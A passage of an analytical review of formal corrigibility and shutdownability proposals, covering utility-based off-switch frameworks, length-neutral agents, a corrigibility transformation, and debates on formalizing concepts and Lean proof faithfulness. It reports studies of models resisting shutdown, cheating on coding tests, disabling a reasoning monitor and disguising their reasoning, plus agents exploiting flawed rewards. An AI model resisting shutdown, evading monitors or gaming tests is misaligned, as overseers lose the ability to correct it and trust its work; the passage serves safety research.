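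The switch-access term has a different fault. It always equals 0 because the switch counts as working in every state. Nayebi counts the switch as working in a state if an order to turn off leads from there to an "agent-off" state, but defines agent-off states to include every state that such an order leads to. The switch therefore counts as working even if someone has cut the wire and the order has no effect. Theorem 1 still holds because an assistant that waits does not disable the switch anyway. Listing the real off states separately would repair the definition, but the term counts any change, so it would then penalize an assistant as much for fixing a broken switch as for breaking a working one.

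Nayebi extends the framework to games with many rounds, where the assistant can choose among several actions to propose. In these games, the low-impact term can make the assistant useless. The conditions on the weights require even the smallest impact penalty to outweigh the whole range of the task reward. With the weights above, an action with an impact of 0.5 loses 2.5 points, while the task reward can add at most 2. If the assistant can propose doing nothing, it will do so and wait for approval, unless some useful action has no measured impact. Armstrong and Levinstein had the same problem with a heavy penalty, but they could reduce its weight, whereas Nayebi's ranking requires the weight to be high.

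The theorem for many rounds also needs a very impatient assistant. It assumes that the safety margin for each ranked term is larger than

2 · (α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅) · γ/(1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor. The margin for low impact is at most α₄, and the sum in brackets is more than 4α₄ because the first three weights are all larger than α₄. The assumption can therefore hold only if 8γ/(1 − γ) is less than 1, which means that γ is below 1/9. Such an assistant values a reward three rounds away at less than 1/700 of the same reward now. Nayebi notes part of this difficulty, for γ of at least 1/2, and suggests limiting the size of rewards.

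The 2015 list also required corrigible successors. Nayebi meets this requirement by assuming that any agent the assistant creates inherits the same five terms. Nayebi also proves that without a restriction like this, no program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever misbehave, though checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

### Corrigible and harmful

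Nayebi proves in Proposition 2 that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent, so even a perfectly corrigible assistant may do harm. In one case, the assistant proposes an action worth −2 to people, when turning the assistant off is worth −1. It tells the truth and waits, but the person always says yes, so the result is −2. In the other, an assistant disables its off switch without asking and then does something useful.

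According to Proposition 3, people will nevertheless not be worse off on average with Nayebi's assistant. The proof uses Carey and Everitt's result that obedience, vigilance and caution together guarantee this. Theorem 1 establishes obedience, but Nayebi assumes that the person is vigilant and that turning the assistant off is harmless on average. The example with −2 violates both assumptions. A vigilant person would turn the assistant off and get −1, which is better but still a loss.

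Carey and Everitt made vigilance the agent's responsibility, whereas Nayebi makes it the user's. Designers can build Nayebi's version without a formula for human values, but most of the guarantee of benefit then depends on the user.

### Thornley's agents without preferences about length

Thornley asks for less than full corrigibility. The three requirements are that an agent obey the shutdown button, not interfere with it, and be competent. It need not repair the button or build corrigible successors. Thornley includes competence and warns that if researchers can offer only useless agents that are safe to shut down, developers may choose useful ones that are not.

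Thornley's theorems describe how the clause conflicts with the rest. An agent that has a preference about whether the button is pressed will try to cause or prevent a press accordingly. Agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a preference, and the more patient they are, the more they will give up to act on it.

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes agents that have preferences between many pairs of possible lives of the same length, but never between lives of different lengths. A "life" here is everything the agent does until shutdown, and an agent that lacks a preference chooses at random. The lack of preference persists however much better one of the lives becomes, whereas an agent that is exactly indifferent between a short life and a long one will prefer the long one if a single coin is added to it. To train an agent to lack these preferences,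 developers give it less reward for repeatedly choosing the same length and make sure that it cannot remember its earlier choices.

With some further conditions, this leads to an agent that maximizes expected utility but ignores how likely each length is. Thornley compares it to a person who is certain that nothing they do can affect their chance of dying at any moment. Such an agent will not sacrifice anything to avoid shutdown, even if it wants more paperclips within each length. This is an advantage because the guarantee does not depend on giving the agent good goals.

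The condition also allows useless agents. An agent that always prefers to move as little as possible qualifies, because it has preferences between many lives of the same length and none between lives of different lengths. Thornley claims only that such preferences can make an agent useful, for example if it wants more money in its user's bank account. The designers have to supply the useful goal separately.

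### Hudson's transformation

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) constructs a corrigible version of a goal that developers already have. The method covers shutdown and any other change to the agent's goal, if the request arrives through a channel the developers designated.

First, the agent gets the ability to refuse requests at no cost. Every action a then has two versions, a₀ (refuse any request) and a₁ (accept it). Write Q(s, a₀) for the total reward the agent could expect under the original goal if it took action a in state s and refused. The new reward is

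R(s, a₀) = Q(s, a₀)
R(s, a₁) = Q(s, a₀) + δ

where δ is a small bonus. The agent receives this reward as soon as it chooses and cares about nothing later, so its discount factor is 0. It picks the action that would be best if it were going to refuse, and then accepts in order to get the bonus.

The off-switch gridworld, where a detour lets the agent disable the interruption mechanism, shows how this works. With δ = 1, the average rewards are:

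| | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse | 42 | 42 |
| Direct route, accept | −29 | 43 |
| Detour to disable the mechanism, refuse | 38 | 38 |
| Detour to disable the mechanism, accept | 38 | 39 |

Under the transformed goal, the agent takes the direct route and accepts the interruption. It has no reason to take the detour because it can refuse the interruption, and the bonus removes any reason to refuse.

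Hudson calls a goal corrigible if guaranteeing that it will survive all designated requests never changes which actions are best. A goal that rewards every action equally meets this condition trivially, since every action is always among the best. An agent with that goal could still disable its button. Hudson's main theorem therefore also guarantees competence, meaning that the transformed agent earns as much by the original goal as the original agent would, up to the first request. The theorem assumes that the world responds only to an agent's actions, not to its goal, much like Holtman's assumption about the reward function in the agent's computer.

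Hudson lists several limits. An agent has no reason to avoid an action that prevents requests if the action doesn't set back its goals, so developers must make sure that interfering always does. The agent may also block a request by accident, or do serious damage before anyone makes one. An extension penalizes creating incorrigible successors, but it needs a list of the actions that would create them.

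Neither Hudson's agent nor Thornley's will maintain its own off switch if doing so reduces its output even slightly. In an example from the 2015 work, an agent produces 100 if it lets its shutdown circuit fail and 99 if it maintains the circuit. Hudson's agent compares 100 + δ with 99 + δ. Thornley's compares 100 with 99 for each length of life and ignores the circuit's effect on that length. Both therefore let the circuit fail. They won't give up any output to resist shutdown or to keep it possible.

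Hudson tested the transformation on three language models, using only a prompt. The models had to write code that could pass its tests only by cheating. A second model read their reasoning and shut them down if they intended to cheat.

| | Basic goal | Basic goal, told they can disable the monitor | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated | 91.7% | 87.0% | 92.2% |
| Disabled the monitor | 0% | 73.4% | 1.0% |
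| Tried to disguise their reasoning | 16.2% | 17.3% | 0.1% |

As the theory predicts, the transformed goal made the models accept being caught but did not make them cheat less. The experiment is only weak evidence about training, because a prompt that describes the transformed goal is also an instruction on how to behave.

### The price of being stoppable

Thorstad argues that research on shutdown has produced designs with a high "safety tax", a loss of performance for the sake of safety. The main example is the work of Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards shutdownable agents*, who train agents according to Thornley's proposal. Some of these agents collect coins on small grids. Their scores are

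Neutrality = −Σ P(l) · log₂ P(l)
Usefulness = Σ P(l) · C(l)/C*(l)

where P(l) is the probability that a run lasts l steps, C(l) is the average number of coins the agent collects in runs of that length, and C*(l) is the most that any agent could collect in them. Neutrality is highest when every length is equally likely.

Suppose a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. The agent can collect at most 1 coin if it doesn't press the button and 2 if it does. An ordinary agent always presses it and gets 2 coins. A perfectly neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 1.5 coins, but still gets the maximum usefulness score of 1 because it collects as many coins as possible at each run length. If the longer run offered 100 coins, the ordinary agent would get 100 and the neutral agent would average 50.5, but the neutral agent's usefulness score would still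 be 1.

Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail for tax evasion, they will be richer if they don't pay their taxes. This reasoning ignores the effect of paying on the chance of jail, just as the agent ignores the effect of the button on the length of its run. Thorstad adds that the loss can grow without limit. The number of coins lost can, but an agent that divides its choices evenly between two lengths always gets at least half of what is available. With ten lengths, it could lose up to 90%.

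Thorstad acknowledges that Cullen and colleagues know their usefulness score differs from what people ordinarily mean by the word. A stronger reply is that the example describes the behaviour Thornley wants to prevent. The button postpones shutdown, and the ordinary agent presses it to get more coins. No design can collect those extra coins and meet the requirement not to interfere with shutdown. Thornley also presents the proposal as a third line of defence, in case developers fail both to give agents the right goals and to make them reliably averse to resisting shutdown.

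Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown, and Thorstad considers the evidence thin. In the most thorough study Thorstad found, Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that continuing would trigger a shutdown. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. These results suggest that much of the resistance came from unclear instructions. But the tests used older models and a harmless task, so they are also poor evidence that a more capable agent with more at stake would comply.

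Hudson agrees that Thornley's approach can reduce performance, and adds that an agent which ignores how likely each length is may plan around a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command. Hudson's transformation is meant to avoid any loss of performance, but it guarantees this only until the first shutdown request. Suppose one coin lies two steps away, three coins lie five steps away in the other direction, and a shutdown request will come after two steps. Hudson's agent plans as if it will refuse the request, so it heads for the three coins, obeys the request after two steps and ends up with no coins. The theorem still holds, because the original agent would also have no coins at that point.

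## The dispute over when to formalize a concept, 2018 to 2026

Harms described corrigibility informally at great length before writing a formula for it, and the formula still rewarded an agent for ruining the world. Some researchers conclude from failures like this one that people keep formalizing concepts they don't yet understand, while others conclude that people come to understand a concept by writing a formula and finding a counterexample.

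### Deconfusion

The case for waiting to formalize a concept comes mainly from MIRI. In *2018 update our new research directions* (2018), Soares and other staff members call their work "deconfusion", which means becoming able to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". Their example is infinity. In 1700 even the best mathematicians were confused about subtracting infinity from both sides of 8 + ∞ = ∞, which seems to leave 8 = 0. Georg Cantor and others later worked out coherent concepts of infinity, which a student can now learn without being as good a mathematician as Cantor.

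The MIRI staff thought that nobody in 2018 understood "optimization", or "aiming" an AI at a goal, as precisely as James Clerk Maxwell's equations describe electromagnetism. Maxwell wrote those equations after Michael Faraday had explored the subject by intuition and filled hundreds of pages with laboratory notes. The MIRI staff also expected powerful AI to require more precision than weak AI. On this view, trivial systems are a symptom of confusion, because people who can't yet say what "impact" is will write a formula for something else.

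But MIRI also lists early statements of corrigibility among its successes at deconfusion. The obvious example is the 2015 paper, much of which consists of formulas that fail. It is also unclear how anyone could tell when a concept is ready to formalize. Faraday could check an intuition with an experiment, while the MIRI staff concede that they must show their progress mostly through abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations.

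Adam Shimi, who came to AI alignment from theoretical computer science, described in 2021 how researchers formalize a concept too early. A researcher who is tired of vague arguments writes down a quick definition and starts proving things about it. This feels like real work, and the researcher forgets to check whether the definition fits the original idea. Shimi admitted doing this with "goal-directedness", the degree to which a system pursues goals. Mathematicians' taste for elegance and generality makes the problem worse, because an elegant definition may omit the detail that matters. Shimi still considered formalization an invaluable tool and advised philosophers and social scientists to do more of it.

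To remedy this, Shimi and the alignment researcher John Wentworth recommend repeatedly returning to the concept's uses. Wentworth wants at least three uses, as different as possible, and compares this to triangulating a point on a map. If the first researchers on low impact had started with a car on a highway and a chemical plant as well as a paperclip factory, they might have seen early that doing nothing can be disastrous and that the size of a change is a poor guide to its harm.

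### Wentworth's test

In 2021 Wentworth also proposed a way to recognize an ad hoc definition before it fails. Suppose an engineer wants to ensure that a signal leaking from a machine carries no information about a secret. The engineer measures information by the squared correlation between the two, ρ(X, Y)², and designs the machine so that this is zero.

A reader supplied a small example of what can go wrong. The leaked signal X is −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the secret Y is X². The average of X is 0 and so is the average of XY, so the correlation is 0. But anyone who sees −2 knows that the secret is 4. Shannon's measure, mutual information, gives the right answer:

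I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y) is the average number of bits needed to send someone the secret, and H(Y | X) is the number needed if that person already knows X. The secret is 1 or 4 with equal probability, so H(Y) is 1 bit. H(Y | X) is 0, so the signal leaks the whole bit.

Wentworth argues that the engineer could have seen the problem in advance. Two sensible arguments for correlation are that it is 0 when the variables are independent and 1 only when one variable determines the other. But ρ(e^X, e^Y)² and countless other formulas also have these properties, so the arguments give no reason to choose correlation over them. The argument about bits allows only one formula. Wentworth credits Shimi with comparing such arguments to a set of equations. If the equations have many solutions, the one chosen may not have the further properties expected of it.

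Harms's power measure does badly on this test, since one could drop or change its baseline term and still claim to be measuring power. Utility indifference is a harder case for Wentworth. It passes the test, because its compensating term is the only one that cancels the probability of a button press whatever that probability is, yet the agent lets its shutdown circuit fail. The formula captures "the chance of a press makes no difference", which isn't what people mean by corrigibility. Passing the test therefore shows that a formula matches an argument, but someone still has to judge whether the argument matches the concept.

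Mutual information has the same limitation. Another reader gave the example of a number from 1 to 10. Learning that it is even gives one bit, and so does learning that it is above 5. But if the number is the height of a wall, the second fact is much more useful to someone choosing a ladder. Shannon's argument leads to a measure of message length, which is only one of the things people mean by information.

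The test also fails to exclude trivial systems. Zero mutual information between a message and its ciphertext is perfect secrecy, so the machine that encrypts everything as "0" satisfies it. The argument about bits covers only what an eavesdropper learns, not what the intended recipient learns.

### Hashed data and limited observers

A reader also objected that mutual information ignores limits on computing power. A cryptographic hash function turns an input into a string that looks random and that nobody can feasibly reverse. If someone computes hash(X) and hash(X + 1) for a random number X and then deletes X, the two strings have high mutual information, because anyone with unlimited time could recover X from one and calculate the other. But nobody with a real computer could find or use the connection.

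Mutual information detects links that no real observer can exploit, while correlation misses some that an observer can. The reader advised keeping track of which way a formula errs. An engineer who insists on zero mutual information will keep the secret but must give up public-key encryption, because there the ciphertext and public key together determine the message. Goldwasser and Micali dealt with this in 1984 by considering only eavesdroppers with limited computing power. For definitions of corrigibility, admitting a machine that is always off is a fairly safe error, but admitting one whose shutdown button is locked in a vault is not.

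The reader suggested that newer work might supply a general measure. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, consider all programs P that can assign probabilities to some data X within a time limit T. They choose the program with the smallest total

|P| + E[log 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length in bits. That length is the "epiplexity", the structure an observer with this time limit can find in the data. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, H_T, which measures what still looks random.

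Their Theorem 9 concerns pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short random seed into a long string that no fast program can tell from a random one. If the seed has k bits and the string has n, the string's Shannon entropy is only k. But for observers limited to polynomial time, its time-bounded entropy is nearly n and its epiplexity is close to constant. The string therefore looks almost completely random to them, with hardly any structure to learn.

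The theorem applies to the hashes if one treats X as the seed and the two hashes together as the stretched string, and assumes that the result is pseudorandom. With 256-bit numbers and hashes, and ignoring constants that matter less as the numbers get longer, the entropies are roughly these:

| | Unlimited observer | Limited observer |
|---|---|---|
| First hash alone | 256 | 256 |
| Second hash alone | 256 | 256 |
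| Both hashes together | 256 | 512 |
| Shared information | 256 | 0 |

The last row is the sum of the first two minus the third. For a limited observer, the hashes share nothing, which is the answer the reader wanted.

This is an improvement, but it loses some of what made Shannon's formula attractive. Finzi and colleagues point out that time-bounded entropies don't obey the usual rules of subtraction, so the amount of shared information can depend on the direction in which it is measured. Someone who has X can calculate hash(X), but someone who has only hash(X) learns practically nothing about X. The engineer can deal with this by measuring only what the leak reveals about the secret. The time limit is a bigger change. An observer with enough time to try every X would find the link, so each limit gives a different measure. No argument about bits determines which one to use, so the engineer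 has to decide how powerful an eavesdropper to assume.

### Proposing and breaking

Christiano and colleagues began their work on the diamond and the camera without a formal account of what it means for a system to know something. They proposed a way to train an honest reporter, looked for a plausible case in which it would produce a dishonest one, and then changed or dropped the proposal. Testing a proposal this way takes little work because the cases are hypothetical, and each failure reveals a requirement that nobody had thought to state.

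The engineer with the leaking machine could work the same way. When zero correlation fails, the engineer can require that X² and Y also be uncorrelated, then sin(X) and Y, and so on. The first added requirement already exposes the leak in the example above. Wentworth mentions this approach and expects the list of requirements to become unmanageable. But a reader noticed that if every function of X must be uncorrelated with every function of Y, their mutual information must be zero. An engineer who kept adding requirements and noticed the pattern would therefore arrive at Shannon's condition.

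There may be no such pattern to notice. Researchers on low impact have replaced one baseline after another and still have none that handles every case. Counterexamples improved their understanding of impact, partly by showing that they lacked a way to distinguish the purpose of a task from the means to it, but did not produce a usable definition.

The method also depends on someone looking for counterexamples, and hardly anyone did for Harms's formula. MIRI describes long preparation and Christiano describes quick proposals, but both leave out the basic step of calculating what a formula gives for a few simple agents.

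### Surviving optimization

In 2022 Wentworth set a more demanding standard: a definition should keep working when something optimizes hard against it. In his story of a Soviet nail factory, planners first rewarded the factory for the number of nails and got tiny useless ones, then rewarded it for total weight and got lumps of steel. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Wentworth called a formula that survives such pressure the "True Name" of a concept and gave mutual information as an example. No adversary can learn a secret from a signal that has zero mutual information with it, though a clever one may learn it from a signal that merely has zero correlation with it by using more advanced statistics.

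Readers pointed out that an adversary may combine several signals. Suppose a secret key and a radio signal are independent random bits, and an electricity meter shows 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Neither the radio nor the meter alone reveals anything about the key, but together they determine it. The formula still holds if the engineer applies it to everything the adversary can observe, taken together.

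Nobody can confirm from a finite sample, also, that mutual information is zero. If two independent coins both land heads, heads, tails, their estimated mutual information is 0.92 bits. To conclude that the true value is zero, an engineer has to rely on knowing how the machine works.

Wentworth replied that small errors in a measure don't matter much in any case. Suppose a measure scores every plan within 1 point of its true value. If the best plan is truly worth 90, it scores at least 89. The plan with the highest score must also score at least 89, so it is truly worth at least 88. Goodhart's law causes trouble only when a measure is badly wrong about some plans, as an impact measure is when it gives an agent no penalty for building a dangerous helper.

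Scott Garrabrant, a MIRI researcher, mostly agreed with Wentworth but objected that robustness is a consequence of having a good definition, not what makes it good. Garrabrant compared this to defining inertia as "it is robust to people trying to push it", which would be a poor definition. Wentworth accepted the objection but suggested that robustness might still be a sufficient condition. In practice, trying to break a definition can show that it is bad, but requiring robustness gives little guidance on how to find a better one.

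Others doubted that safety properties need this kind of robustness. In an online discussion of Wentworth's argument, one participant asked where the adversary would come from, arguing that a system trying to defeat its own safety measures is already unsafe, so its designers must have made their mistake earlier. Another answered that the adversary is the agent's own planning. If an agent has learned to value diamonds and searches for the plan with the highest value, it will find any plan that produces fakes it can't distinguish from diamonds, as long as the fakes are easier to make.

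A third participant replied that agents need not search in this way. An agent rewarded in training for real diamonds has learned to think about geology, and it has no particular reason to look for flaws in its own idea of a diamond. People, for example, live by values that nobody has specified robustly. The first reply was that a new environment may contain fakes that never came up in training, and that making them could then seem an obvious plan.

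Experiments in small simulated worlds give some idea of how often optimization turns harmful. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) mixed a true reward with a random one in varying proportions and trained agents on the mixture with increasing optimization pressure. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true reward peaked and then fell. They call the effect common but not universal. The figure depends on how they built the imperfect rewards, and the agents couldn't build a helper or deceive an overseer, so we can't infer from it how often definitions of corrigibility would fail.

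Karwowski and colleagues also propose stopping optimization before the true reward can start to fall, as a different remedy. They cite an earlier proof that no non-trivial substitute for a true reward is guaranteed to be safe from exploitation. The proof has to exclude trivial substitutes because a reward that never changes is safe from exploitation, although an agent learns nothing from it.

How robust a definition needs to be depends on how it is used. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) treats flaws in an otherwise aligned main system as a smaller concern than flaws in the helper systems developers use to align it, because training the main system can amount to searching for the helper's mistakes. Harms's power measure needed to be especially robust. Harms wanted an agent that does nothing except maximize it, so a single higher-scoring way to ruin the world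 was enough to defeat it. A definition can be less robust if it is one check among several. Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) predicts that AI safety will come from many such layers rather than one brilliant idea, though the layers help only if no single trivial system passes all of them.

### Properties that depend on people

Whether a remark is advice or manipulation depends partly on the listener. A reader of Wentworth's 2022 essay noted that people and cultures disagree on where the line is, and that one person's preferences are often inconsistent. Which preferences an AI should respect is then a moral question that studying the AI cannot answer. On this view, properties such as corrigibility are relations between a system and particular people, so no condition on the system alone can define them.

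Whether a chatbot meets Carey and Everitt's vigilance condition can depend on who is using it. Suppose a chatbot describes its faults accurately but in technical language. An expert who reads the description will turn the chatbot off when it becomes harmful, but a child will not. The chatbot ensures vigilance only with the expert, even though it behaves the same way with both.

Wentworth thinks such properties may look messy only because nobody has found the right description yet. The value of a nail depends on complicated facts about everyone who might use it, but competitive markets and reputations lead factories to produce valuable nails, and economists have clear mathematics for both. Another reader objected that this works only under conditions like today's and would fail if, for example, the factory's owner became too clever. Wentworth answered that the mathematics also describes the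 conditions under which the market fails.

A relation can have an exact definition. Time-bounded entropy depends on the observer, and semantic security depends on what the eavesdropper can compute. The relational view does establish that the people must appear somewhere in the formula. Carey and Everitt include them, so their definition excludes the charming chatbot and the button in the vault. It still admits a chatbot that closes itself at once, so including people does not replace a competence clause. Including them also makes the definition much harder to apply, because nobody can check whether a system satisfies it without knowing the user's true utility function.

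### What a proof checker confirms

Mathematicians have recently run into faulty definitions on a large scale. They increasingly write theorems in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement is what its author meant.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates the difference with the theorem that a continuous function f on a compact set K reaches a maximum. (On the number line, a compact set is one that is bounded and includes its endpoints.) Here are three ways to write it:

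- If K is not empty, there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K.
- There is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K.
- For every y in K, there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x).

The first statement is correct. The second is false, because an empty set contains no x. The third is true but trivial, since one can always choose x = y, and it would hold even for a function with no maximum. A computer that checks only whether a statement is well formed would accept all three.

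Such errors are common in the collections of problems that researchers use to test AI provers. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five collections, about 10,000 problems in all. They found 398 faults that a computer could certify, such as statements with counterexamples or with conditions that nothing can meet. Half of these were in one collection that had declared statements as axioms, which lets a prover "prove" them by citing them. Many problems also appear in several versions, so the total is not an error rate. The formal version of one problem required a sequence to have no period shorter than N, but Lean could trivially prove that every sequence has one, so no sequence met the requirement and any conclusion followed.

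Misstatements can make a test harder as well as easier. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that were impossible to prove. Two AI provers had solved none of the uncorrected versions. After the corrections, one solved three and the other solved two. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found 16 unprovable problems in another version of one collection, along with others whose goals were simpler than the original problems.

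The best-known case is Problem 124 on a list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In late 2025 Aristotle, an AI system made by Harmonic, proved the version written in Lean. Ammanamanchi and colleagues say that this version was weaker than Erdős intended and that nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. But Thomas Bloom, who runs the list, said in the Lean community's Zulip chat archive (2025) that the proof was correct and solved the problem as Erdős had asked it in at least one source. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Erdős was sometimes unclear and that Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of such problems. So the Lean statement may have been faithful to what Erdős wrote but not the question mathematicians wanted answered.

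Other cases on the same list were plain mistakes. The Lean version of Problem 480 required m ≠ 0 where it should have required n ≠ 0, and Problem 56 lacked a necessary condition. Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that AI provers are also good at detecting misstated problems, because a surprisingly easy proof suggests an error in the statement. This is a fast version of proposing formal statements and then trying to break them, and it is some of the best evidence for that approach.

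Researchers now also guard against trivial statements directly. The instructions for an AI system in *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) describe wrong, vacuous or trivially true statements as the main way translation into Lean fails. They forbid the system to weaken a claim so that a proof goes through. If the honest statement is too hard to prove, the system must leave a gap, which Lean marks with the word "sorry".

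*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes an automatic test much like the vacuity checks chip designers use. It replaces a theorem's conclusion with a meaningless one and runs the proof again. If the proof still works, the original conclusion was irrelevant to it, most likely because the theorem's conditions contradict each other. A formula about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals prompted the test. Its Lean version was judged faithful when translated back into ordinary mathematics, but its conditions could not all be true together.

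A theorem can also be correct and non-trivial but different from the one people think it is. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, discusses the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, about 45% of them with Lean code. In a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), the post counts 290 theorems with such code and estimates that in 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the paper, so the code doesn't confirm the conjecture, and OpenAI had never said that it did. Xena regards Lean code as important evidence but recommends testing AI-written code before relying on it.

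Proof checkers such as Lean would catch only some of the errors researchers make when they define safety properties. Carey and Everitt printed a strict inequality that makes one of their theorems false, and Lean would have rejected the proof. Nayebi's term for access to the off switch always equals zero, even if someone has cut the wire, but Lean would accept the main theorem because it is still true. Experts in mathematics can usually agree that a formal statement is not the one they wanted. Corrigibility researchers agree less about this. For example, Soares and colleagues consider an agent that encourages its own shutdown a failure, while Goldstein considers it a safety device.
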